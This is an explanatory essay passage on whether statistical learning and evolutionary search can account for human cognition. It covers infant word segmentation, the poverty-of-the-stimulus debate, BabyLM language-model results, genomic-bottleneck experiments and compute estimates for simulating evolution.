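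All of this has to be settled for a mechanism match, but a performance match needs only a rule that works. Backpropagation already trains very large networks without having to solve the brain's problems with one-way synapses or negative firing rates. If the brain's rule is weaker than backpropagation, machines lose nothing by not having it. If it is better, as Song and colleagues suggest it may be for animals, engineers could adopt it once someone has worked it out, or compensate with more data and computing. It would threaten the sufficiency claim only if it achieved something that no known rule could achieve with any practical amount of data and computing. The animal experiments can't show whether it does, because they test which algorithm fits the recordings, not how much different algorithms can learn.

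## How far does statistical learning go on the data a child gets?

Children are a good benchmark for learning methods because researchers know roughly how much data a child gets. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that a child has heard between 10 and 50 million words by the age of five. She already speaks her language well by then. A known method that learned as much from the same input would strongly support the sufficiency claim. If every known method needed thousands of times more, something would be missing, although it might be only what evolution had put in the child's brain before she heard anything.

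### Weighing sight against touch

Some perception does work like statistical inference. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a small ridge that they could see and feel at the same time. Both senses make errors. If the errors are independent, the most precise estimate is an average in which each sense counts in proportion to its reliability, which is one divided by its squared error. The weight for sight and the error of the combined estimate are

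$$w_s = \frac{1/\sigma_s^2}{1/\sigma_s^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2} \qquad \sigma_{both} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_s^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the typical error of sight and $\sigma_t$ that of touch. With errors of 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch, the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. A ridge that looks 55 mm high and feels 60 mm high should seem 56 mm high. The combined error is about 0.89 mm, slightly better than sight alone.

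Ernst and Banks first measured how precisely each person could judge the ridge's height by sight alone and by touch alone, and used those measurements to predict how they would judge it with both senses. They then made the seen and felt heights differ slightly and added noise to the image. The judgments came close to the predictions. People relied mostly on sight when the image was clear and mostly on touch when it was very noisy.

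Critics of Bayesian psychology complain that its models can fit anything. In the bear and pear example, the listener put "pear" at 75% because she had expected it with a probability of 90%. If she had said 50%, a modeller could have assumed an expectation of 75%, and if she had said 25%, an expectation of 50%, so every answer is optimal for some prior. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this complaint in 2012, comparing such models to just-so stories. Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied that the Bayesian framework is a language for writing models, which no experiment could refute, but that each model written in it makes predictions that can fail. This reply works well for Ernst and Banks, who fixed the weights before they looked at the combined judgments, but less well for a model of reasoning if the modeller chose the prior after seeing the behaviour.

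### Two minutes of nonsense

Infants also pick up statistics from speech. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as *bidaku* and *golabu*, in random order and without pauses. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next syllable, but at the end of a word any of the other three words could follow, each with probability one third. Afterwards the infants listened about 0.8 seconds longer to sequences that straddled a word boundary than to the words themselves. Infants in this kind of test often listen longer to what is new to them, so these infants had probably picked out the words.

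The straddling sequences had also occurred less often than the words, so the infants might have noticed only the difference in frequency. The same researchers equalised the frequencies in 1998 and got the same result. But when Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler mixed words of two and three syllables in 2010, infants of this age failed to pick out the words. Infants can therefore track transitions, but this is probably not enough to find the words in ordinary speech.

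### Dense experience or models of the world?

The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein think such learning could explain a great deal of the rest of cognition. In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), they argued that a brain, like a large artificial network, adjusts an enormous number of connections until they fit an enormous number of examples, and needs no explicit rules to do so. They compared this to evolution, which produced wings without a theory of flight.

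A system of this kind is reliable only within the range of its experience. The five-neuron network that imitated $x^2$ between 0 and 1 gave a badly wrong answer at 2. Hasson and colleagues accept this limit, but argue that if experience covers the world densely enough, almost every new case lies between old ones. Someone who has seen thousands of faces from every angle can then recognise a new one without knowing any geometry.

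In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) explains how engineers trained language models without needing people to supply the right answers. A model guesses the next word of a text, and the text then supplies the correction. He argues that much of recent AI consists of finding such corrections in unlikely places, and that brains may have found them too. If today's systems are good models of human learning, which he leaves open, they support the old idea that a single gradual, error-driven process operates across many domains. He adds that they also depend on architectures far beyond what the psychologists who first proposed it had in mind.

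In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued instead that people build causal models of the world from reusable parts. Someone looking at a tower of blocks can judge whether it will fall and what would happen if the top block were made of lead. A network trained only to predict falls would have to learn the second task separately. Lake and colleagues also believe that infants start with some grasp of physical objects and other people's goals, which would help explain why people need so much less practice than machines at an unfamiliar game.

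Their best evidence came from handwriting. In 2015 Lake and two colleagues wrote a program that treats a character as a series of pen strokes and uses Bayesian inference to work out which strokes produced it. The program saw one example of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find another example of it among 20 characters. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a convolutional network.

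The two positions are closer than they look, because whether dense data are enough depends on how the learner represents them. A character from a new alphabet may be unlike anything the learner has seen when compared pixel by pixel, but as a set of strokes it is a new arrangement of familiar parts, well within the range of the learner's experience. People gave Lake's program its representation, but networks can acquire some of the ability to recombine familiar parts through training. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard network on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented vocabulary, and it learned to combine new words about as systematically as people do.

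Human mistakes might show which description of people is better. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), including Lake, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which a person sees a few examples of a hidden rule for coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The team took a short program for the correct rule, had a language model propose small edits, and kept the edited programs that produced exactly the person's wrong answer. They found such programs for about half of the errors. On one set of puzzles, the programs that reproduced errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% when the same procedure had to reproduce correct answers. People therefore seem to have settled for rules that were too simple.

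This is weaker evidence for mental rules than it seems, because the procedure also reproduced about half of the errors made by large language models trained to reason, and those errors had the same features. A trained network can therefore behave as if it followed short rules, whether or not it uses them internally.

An older objection to statistical inference in general is that a Bayesian learner can only redistribute belief among hypotheses it could already express. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that such a learner never acquires a new concept. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reply in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that a few primitive ideas can combine into an unlimited number of others. For example, to *lift* something is to cause it to go up. Similarly, people write useful new programs in the language Python every day, though none of these programs lets Python express something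 it couldn't express before. This is a good answer as long as the primitives are rich enough, and evolution is the obvious candidate for the source of most of them.

### Too little evidence for grammar?

The longest-running debate over whether children get enough data is about language. The linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the *poverty of the stimulus* holds that they do not.

1. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many different grammars.
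2. Children nevertheless reliably arrive at the right one.
3. A general-purpose learner would have no reason to choose that grammar over the others.
4. So children must have inborn biases specific to language.

English questions are the standard example. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, the speaker moves "is" to the front. A child could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is", or to move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for this sentence, but for "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children between three and five use the correct rule, although sentences that distinguish the two are rare. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, and found 0.22% in their own collection of text and speech.

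A child can still hear many examples of a rare kind of sentence. If sentences average five words, a child who has heard ten million words has heard two million sentences, and 0.22% of those is 4,400. Step 3 is also doubtful, because every learner has some inductive bias, and a general preference for simple hypotheses might be enough to pick the right grammar. Even if the conclusion were true, it would not refute the sufficiency claim, since evolution could have supplied the biases.

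Some nativists have appealed to a theorem that Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold imagined a learner who hears the sentences of a language in any order, with repetitions, and never hears which strings are not sentences. After each sentence, the learner guesses a grammar. It succeeds if it eventually guesses a correct grammar and never changes its guess again.

Suppose one possible language has a single sentence, "ba". A second has "ba" and "baba", a third adds "bababa", and so on. Another language is infinite and allows any number of repetitions. A malicious speaker can say "ba" until the learner guesses the first language, which it must eventually do because that might be the right one. The speaker then adds "baba" until the learner guesses the second language, and continues in this way forever. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never settles on it.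 So no learner can master all the finite languages and the infinite one. Most families of grammar that linguists have studied include all of these languages, so this result seemed to prove that children could not learn a language unless they knew in advance which grammars to ignore.

Parents are not malicious speakers. If they produce sentences with some regular frequency, then what they never say is also evidence. Take the third and fourth toy languages and suppose that speakers use all their sentences equally often. If the fourth were right, the chance of hearing 20 sentences without a single "babababa" would be

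$$(3/4)^{20} \approx 0.003$$

A learner who first thought the two equally likely would now favour the third by about 315 to 1, although nobody had corrected her.

In 1969 James Horning proved that a Bayesian learner can identify an important type of grammar in this way with probability one. Clark (2001) goes further in his thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, arguing that a learner can identify nearly every class of language that interests linguists if an ergodic random process generates the sentences. Landgrebe and Smith would reject that assumption, but a child probably needs only fairly stable frequencies. The more serious limitation is that these results don't limit how long learning takes. A learner could satisfy Horning's theorem and still need a million years, so we need experiments to find out whether five years are enough.

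### Models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child gets. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes its fourth round. One track allows 10 million words of training text and another allows 100 million. A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

The main test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model is right about a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer of a group is right 96% of the time. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from several rounds. GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024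 round, scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million.

Progress since then has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the GPT-BERT models the organisers had trained for comparison. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, and the best comparison model averaged 63.0. Many teams ordered the text from simple to complex, as a parent might, but changes to the architecture or the training task worked better.

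*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the public leaderboard for the 2026 round was about 81% in early May. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list ten leading models in that round's 10-million-word track as of 8 September, with BLiMP scores from 67% to 73%. These scores are lower than GPT-BERT's, perhaps partly because the organisers have limited repetition of the text since 2025. The same models were barely above chance, if at all, at judging everyday physical actions, and scored between 17% and 29% at keeping track of objects that someone moves between boxes. The 2025 version of that test offered five possible answers, so guessing would have scored 20%.

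Even these results may overstate what the models can learn from the data a child gets. The rules still allow ten passes through the text, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers originally defended repetition by saying that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, also used a large language model to summarise and translate their training text. Their entry led the multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline, but their small model may have benefited indirectly from far more language than any child hears.

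BLiMP mostly tests constructions that are common in any text. Yang and colleagues built a harder test from four phenomena that linguists use to argue for the poverty of the stimulus. The first is the question rule. The second is the *island*, a part of a sentence from which a question word cannot move. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. The third is the use of reflexives, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", where replacing "herself" with "himself" makes it ungrammatical. The fourth is the contraction "wanna", which works in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

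Researchers trained networks like GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on transcribed speech and simple written texts. The table shows the percentage of times the models preferred the grammatical sentence.

| Phenomenon | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | Original GPT-2 (40 gigabytes of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| Yes/no questions | 55 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
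| Reflexives | 53 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
| *Wanna* | 65 | 75 | 92 | 44 |

The models learned something about islands and *wanna* from only 10 million words, without any bias designed for language. Nor did they depend on direct examples. When the team removed the sentences that plainly distinguish right from wrong rules, the average score at 10 million words was 64%, compared with 60% when they left them in. This counts against step 3 of Chomsky's argument, because a general learner can evidently get some guidance from related constructions. (GPT-2's poor score on *wanna* probably reflects how rare the word is in written text.)

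On questions, however, training on ten times as much text brought no improvement, though children master the rule before they have heard 50 million words. A much larger recent model, GPT-5.4, scored over 90% on every part of the test, so a trained network can learn this distinction, but apparently not from the amount of language a child hears.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, as several researchers have claimed they do, nor prove it. That seems right. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data, a model's behaviour depends mainly on its inductive bias, which includes its architecture and training method. The failures therefore show that these particular networks have unsuitable biases, and a different network might do better with the same data.

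### Languages that no one speaks

Chomsky also objects that language models would learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing from them about the human capacity for language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024. They altered English text in various ways and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each version. Some versions scrambled the words of each sentence. A subtler one moved the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural to four words after the verb, a rule that requires counting and that no known language uses.

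The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than any of the altered versions. The scrambled versions are weak evidence, because scrambling destroys information that any learner would need. The counting rule is more informative because it is perfectly regular, and the models still learned it less efficiently than ordinary English, though the gap was smaller. A 2025 study of more languages, led by Xiulin Yang, who also led the work on the four phenomena above, found that GPT-2 mostly distinguished real languages from impossible ones. So Chomsky's objection is wrong as a general claim. Networks without built-in grammar have a bias in roughly the human direction, but it is weaker than the one he attributes to children.

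### One child's view

Children also see what people are talking about. Wai Keen Vong, Lake and two colleagues used recordings from a camera that one child wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of six months and two years. The 61 hours of recordings cover about 1% of his waking life in that period. Their network learned to match video frames with what adults were saying at the time. If the child saw a ball while his mother said "ball", training moved the network's internal descriptions of the picture and the utterance closer together. It moved the descriptions of mismatched pictures and utterances apart.

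In the main test, the network was given a word and chose among four pictures from the child's own surroundings. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is impressive for so little experience, and it makes it less plausible that a learner needs inborn word-learning rules to connect its first nouns with objects. But the test covered only 22 categories, nearly all of them visible things, and the network received transcribed words, so it did not have to find words in continuous speech as Saffran's infants did. The study did not address grammar or words such as "because".

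### Counting the gap

Large language models train on far more words than a child hears. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, at about 15 trillion tokens and a 13-year-old at about 100 million words. A token is a word or a piece of one, and English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so Llama 3 was trained on about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many as the teenager has heard. At her rate, hearing that many would take around 1.5 million years. The paper calls the difference three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures imply five. The Chinese company Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025. By the same conversion, that is 270,000 times the teenager's total and more than 500,000 times that of a five-year-old who has heard 50 million words.

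These ratios exaggerate the inefficiency of machines, because the large models learn much more than a first language. Their training text spans dozens of languages and includes law, chemistry and computer code. Most of it seems unnecessary for learning basic English grammar. Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models score about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On tests of language understanding, however, the small models remain well behind both the Llama model and people. Because the gap varies with the ability tested, no single ratio describes it.

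### Inheritance, senses or a better rule?

One explanation is that children inherit biases that networks lack. Some of the best evidence comes from deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no common language when schools first brought them together, starting in the late 1970s, and began to create one. In 2004, Ann Senghas and colleagues found that the first generation tended to express a movement such as rolling downhill in one gesture that combined the rolling and the direction. Signers who had joined later, as young children, used a separate sign for each. They had made the language more systematic than the version they learned, so at least part of its structure came from the learners. A general tendency to break experience into reusable parts could produce the same effect, though, so the bias need not be specific to language.

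Attempts to build such biases into networks have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained one network on nested brackets before training it on English, guided another with the grammatical structure of each sentence, and gave a third a short memory that lengthened during training, as a child's does. All three methods improved grammar in general, but none consistently closed the gap on the four difficult phenomena. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths instead trained a network on many artificial languages drawn from a Bayesian prior, so that it acquired the prior before it was trained on the data. It could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples, but the benefit for English was modest. If children inherit the right bias, nobody has yet specified it, and it must also be compact enough for a genome to encode.

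Another explanation is that words are only a small part of a child's data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a rough estimate. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, that comes to

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

Llama 3's training text is $6 \times 10^{13}$ bytes at about four bytes per token, so by this count the child has had slightly more data than the machine. But successive moments of vision are extremely repetitive, and a byte of vision carries little information about how questions work. Blind children also acquire language without the visual data. This is evidence against the need for vision, but much weaker evidence against the need for experience outside text, because blind children still touch things, move around and talk with people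 who respond to them.

Machine experiments have not found much benefit from pictures so far. One paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models trained on images and text tend to do worse on language-only tests. The only 2025 entry in the track for images and text scored below the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image descriptions they supplied held the competitors back. Captioned photographs also lack much of what a child gets in a kitchen, where the child can drop things and hear someone name them. In another track, small models were trained on a larger model's responses to their output, which is closer to conversation, but they generally did worse than models trained only on text.

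The remaining possibility is that the brain learns more from each sentence. BabyLM shows that learning methods matter. Trained on 100 million words, a plain GPT-2 scores 75% on BLiMP, while GPT-BERT, which fills in missing words as well as predicting the next one, scores 86%. Both networks learn by backpropagation, so the difference reflects the architecture and the training task. A different rule for credit assignment might or might not bring further gains. Song and colleagues' prospective configuration is a candidate, but nobody has shown that it reduces the number of words a language model needs.

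None of these explanations has enough support to rule out the others, and the truth is probably a mixture. Evolutionary search could in principle rediscover an inherited bias, and richer experience is only more data for the same methods, so only a better learning rule could count against the claim that learning, statistics and evolutionary search are together sufficient to reproduce what brains do.

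Experiments could separate the effects of a language-specific bias, a better learning rule and richer experience by changing one at a time and measuring how many words a network needs to reach a fixed score. If a change reduces the requirement from 100 million words to 10 million, it accounts for a factor of ten. A language-specific bias should bring such a reduction in Dutch and Chinese as well as English, make rules that depend on counting harder to learn, and give no help in recognising objects. A better learning rule should reduce the data needed for all these tasks, even with the same architecture and starting weights. To test richer experience, researchers would train the same network on the same sentences, with and without the sights and actions that accompanied them. This would require recordings of far more than 1% of a childhood, and a robot or simulated body if acting matters as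 well as watching. English questions would be a good place to begin, since adding more text of the same kind has made no difference to how well networks handle them.

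## What did evolution supply, and could a search supply it again?

If children inherit a bias that helps them learn, that bias has to fit in their genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the units in which DNA stores information. Each base pair is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, so the whole genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared this capacity with what a complete list of a brain's connections would require. In a brain of $10^{11}$ neurons, it takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits to name the neuron at the far end of one synapse. At a thousand synapses per neuron there are $10^{14}$ synapses, so the list needs

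$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if genes did nothing except wire the brain. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 15,000 times too small for the list. Only a very small nervous system has a wiring diagram that would fit in a genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome could store the whole diagram many times over.

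Zador concluded that the genes of larger animals encode compact rules for wiring. For example, the short rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. More useful rules might connect cells that carry matching surface molecules, or repeat one small circuit thousands of times as the brain grows.

Such rules can evidently produce specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. In other cases the rules seem to provide a framework that experience fills in. Young rats form a mental map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but what goes on the map depends on where they are. Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring of this kind and relatively little from clever learning.

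### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a compact code can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. A large network did the task, and a much smaller one, representing the genome, generated the large one's weights. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. The small network computed the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels, so running it once for every pair produced all the weights.

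In each round, the large network trained on the task for a while, and the small network then learned to reproduce the resulting weights. Its imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds on handwritten digits, 1,973 numbers in the small networks were enough to generate almost all of the 636,010 in the large one.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
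|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on all three. In the video game BeamRider, networks compressed about 3,500-fold still played almost perfectly from the start. Compression also removed some unwanted behaviors. Ordinary networks controlling a simulated cheetah often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back, which earned nearly as much reward as running. Networks generated from a compressed code made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the team increased gravity by 50%.

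However, the compressed networks only had a head start. They improved along the same curve as networks with random starting weights, whereas children are unusual in how quickly they learn from little data. A code derived from handwritten digits slowed down learning about pictures of clothes. But a code derived from photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, while using 92 times fewer values.

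Later experiments extend the idea to networks with memory. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained networks to determine whether the last $n$ digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, for every $n$ up to 40. The number of trained weights grew steadily with $n$ when they trained the connections between modules directly, but hardly grew when a small generator network produced those connections. In small modules, the generated connections also withstood random damage better. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from an artificial genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. However, the random sample was small, and the two groups also differed in how their weights were distributed.

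These results make Zador's conclusion more plausible, but the compression is still far below the 600,000-fold a human brain would need. More importantly, Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with backpropagation. They acknowledge that copying learned weights back into the genome resembles Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on what they have learned, and is biologically unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that good compact codes exist for some tasks, but not that blind variation and selection would find them. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, attempts to evolve networks have not yet discovered powerful architectures systematically, as evolution did.

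### From chimpanzee to human

Nielsen, in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, estimated how much of the inheritance is specifically human. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumed for the sake of argument that half of those bits concern the brain. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 125 million bits are equivalent to about 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. The true figure may be much smaller, because many differences between the two genomes probably have no effect.

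This limits how much evolution can have added to turn an ape that cannot learn English into one that can. The addition clearly matters. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and she learned to say only about four words. But the estimate leaves out everything that humans and chimpanzees share, which may include most of what an intelligent machine would need. It also leaves out what people learn from their surroundings.

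A short description can still be hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits on one line, but finding it by trying keys at random would take longer than the age of the universe. Nielsen's number suggests that people might one day understand the genetic recipe for human intelligence, but it is little help in estimating how long a search for that recipe would take.

### Knowledge, or a learner with goals?

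Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote cognition as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for inborn algorithms, $r$ for inborn ways of representing things, $k$ for inborn knowledge and $e$ for experience. A completely blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and almost no $a$. Marcus, a psychologist, believes that people start with much more. He proposed ten candidates for machinery that AI systems might also need from the start:

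- representations of objects
- structured, algebra-like representations
- operations on variables
- a distinction between a kind of thing and a particular example of it
- a capacity to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a way to represent what objects can be used for
- continuity in space and time
- causality
- the recognition that a pattern stays the same when it moves
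- the weighing of costs against benefits

He later thought he should have included time. He presented the list in a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, who replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

Marcus's main example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its programmers supplied the rules of each game, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and convolutional layers, although DeepMind had described this line of work as starting from a blank slate. In 2019 DeepMind removed part of what it had supplied. Its program MuZero had to learn what its moves would lead to when it looked ahead, and it played the same games about as well. MuZero kept the search procedure, so Marcus's point still partly holds.

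Marcus also objects to the reply that evolution is only a slower kind of learning. If "learning" covers every change over time, he says, we might as well say that rocks learn their shapes. He is right that calling evolution "learning" doesn't settle the question. But as with Chomsky's inborn biases, someone can accept all ten items and still believe the sufficiency claim, because Marcus describes evolution as a way of building machinery with prior knowledge inside.

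At the other extreme, some see the brain as a *universal learning machine*, in which genes supply a learning procedure, a rough layout, a reward system and a few simple circuits, and experience supplies the rest. Supporters cite the ferrets that learned to see with cortex normally used for hearing, and blind people who navigate by echoes using regions that normally handle vision. Critics reply that rerouted regions work less well than the usual ones, and that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone. Supporters can answer that a region becomes visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and the eyes connect to the same place in everyone.

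They also argue that the genome is too small for much specialised machinery. But the human genome could just hold a language model with 1.5 billion weights stored at four bits each, or 6 billion bits in total. Although genes have many other jobs, even a small fraction of that capacity leaves room for a large number of specific circuits.

A third view is that evolution set the goals of a general learner. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life, and that inborn circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus steer this learning by supplying rewards, drives and reflexes. In 2016, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording made the related proposal that different brain areas learn by reducing different kinds of error, and that evolution specified those errors, when each becomes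 important, and architectures suited to each problem.

An experiment with rats demonstrates an inborn reward circuit. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever appeared just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before tasting any salt in their new condition. They had never been short of salt before, so they could not have learned from experience that it was now worth having.

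Anyone who holds this view has to explain how genes can attach a reward to something the brain hasn't learned about yet. No gene can specify which neurons will come to represent a friend's face. But a crude inborn signal could start the process. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues gave a vision program a single built-in detector for moving things that make other things move. In videos of people, such things are usually hands, so the detector picked out examples from which the program learned to recognise hands in general. Because people tend to look at what they are picking up, the program could then use those hand movements to learn to tell where a person is looking.

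The third view fits the animal evidence better than either extreme because it allows for both a flexible cortex and specific instincts. It is still unclear how much room it leaves for inborn knowledge in humans. If it is right, engineers have a smaller problem, since they would need to find a learning procedure, an architecture and a set of rewards instead of dozens of finished mental faculties.

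### A search has succeeded once

Evolution produced intelligence without a designer or any understanding of intelligence. If Anyone Builds It's *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page accompanying a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, uses this to answer the claim that nobody can build an intelligence they don't understand.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a more careful version of the argument, simplified below.

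1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So producing it is not extraordinarily hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run as much evolutionary search as nature did.
4. So engineers will be able to produce human-level intelligence this way.

Steps 2 and 3 are doubtful, and the argument has a further gap that neither covers. Natural selection worked on real cells, with all their chemistry, while a simulated search can use only what the simulation contains. In 1996 Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high tone from a low one. Some components had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them. The evolutionary search had used physical effects that a standard circuit diagram leaves out. Natural selection may have done the same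 in brains, so the argument alone cannot rule out that brains depend on a biological process missing from the simulation.

### The bill for a second evolution

To estimate how much computation step 3 needs, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. There are about $10^{19}$ insects alive, and giving each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes $10^{24}$. Allowing a factor of ten for all other animals raises this to $10^{25}$. They assumed that a computer simulates a billion years of these nervous systems in one year. This would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. A year has about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the totals are $3 \times 10^{38}$ and $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP. The lower total looks too low, because even their least demanding neuron model, at about one operation per second per neuron, gives $3 \times 10^{41}$.

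Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, got a similar result in 2020. She multiplied about $10^{25}$ operations per second, for all the nervous systems alive at one time, by $10^{16}$ seconds, which is roughly 300 million years:

$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes this "evolution anchor" as one of six ways she used biology to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Another, the "lifetime anchor", counts only the computation one brain does while it grows up. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, a common estimate for the brain, thirty years come to about $10^{24}$ operations.

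| What the computation covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One brain growing up | $10^{24}$ |
| Largest published estimate for training an AI model | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| All nervous systems during evolution (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ |
| The same (Shulman and Bostrom) | $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |

By these figures, the largest training run has already used about 500 times as much computation as a human upbringing. Repeating evolution would take 200 trillion times as much as that training run.

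In their draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to cap the computation evolution required, starting from the energy Earth receives from the Sun. They got an upper limit of $2 \times 10^{40}$ operations by assuming the efficiency of a human body, and $6 \times 10^{40}$ by assuming that of a brain. These limits are hard to accept. If a brain does $10^{15}$ operations a second on 20 watts, all the sunlight that struck Earth in $10^{16}$ seconds could have powered nearly $10^{47}$ operations at the same efficiency, so the limits depend on counting only a tiny fraction of that light.

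Engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Computers run on mains electricity, so engineers don't need to evolve a metabolism. They can stop selecting for resistance to parasites, avoid mutations that are always fatal, and reward intelligence directly, whereas in nature a bigger brain often needs more food than it helps an animal get. Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good way to choose between these numbers. Applied to Cotra's figure, they give $10^{36}$, $10^{31}$ and $10^{16}$ FLOP. The first is two billion times the compute used in the largest training run, and a single modern AI chip could do the last in about ten seconds, so we can't tell from these estimates whether repeating evolution is practical.

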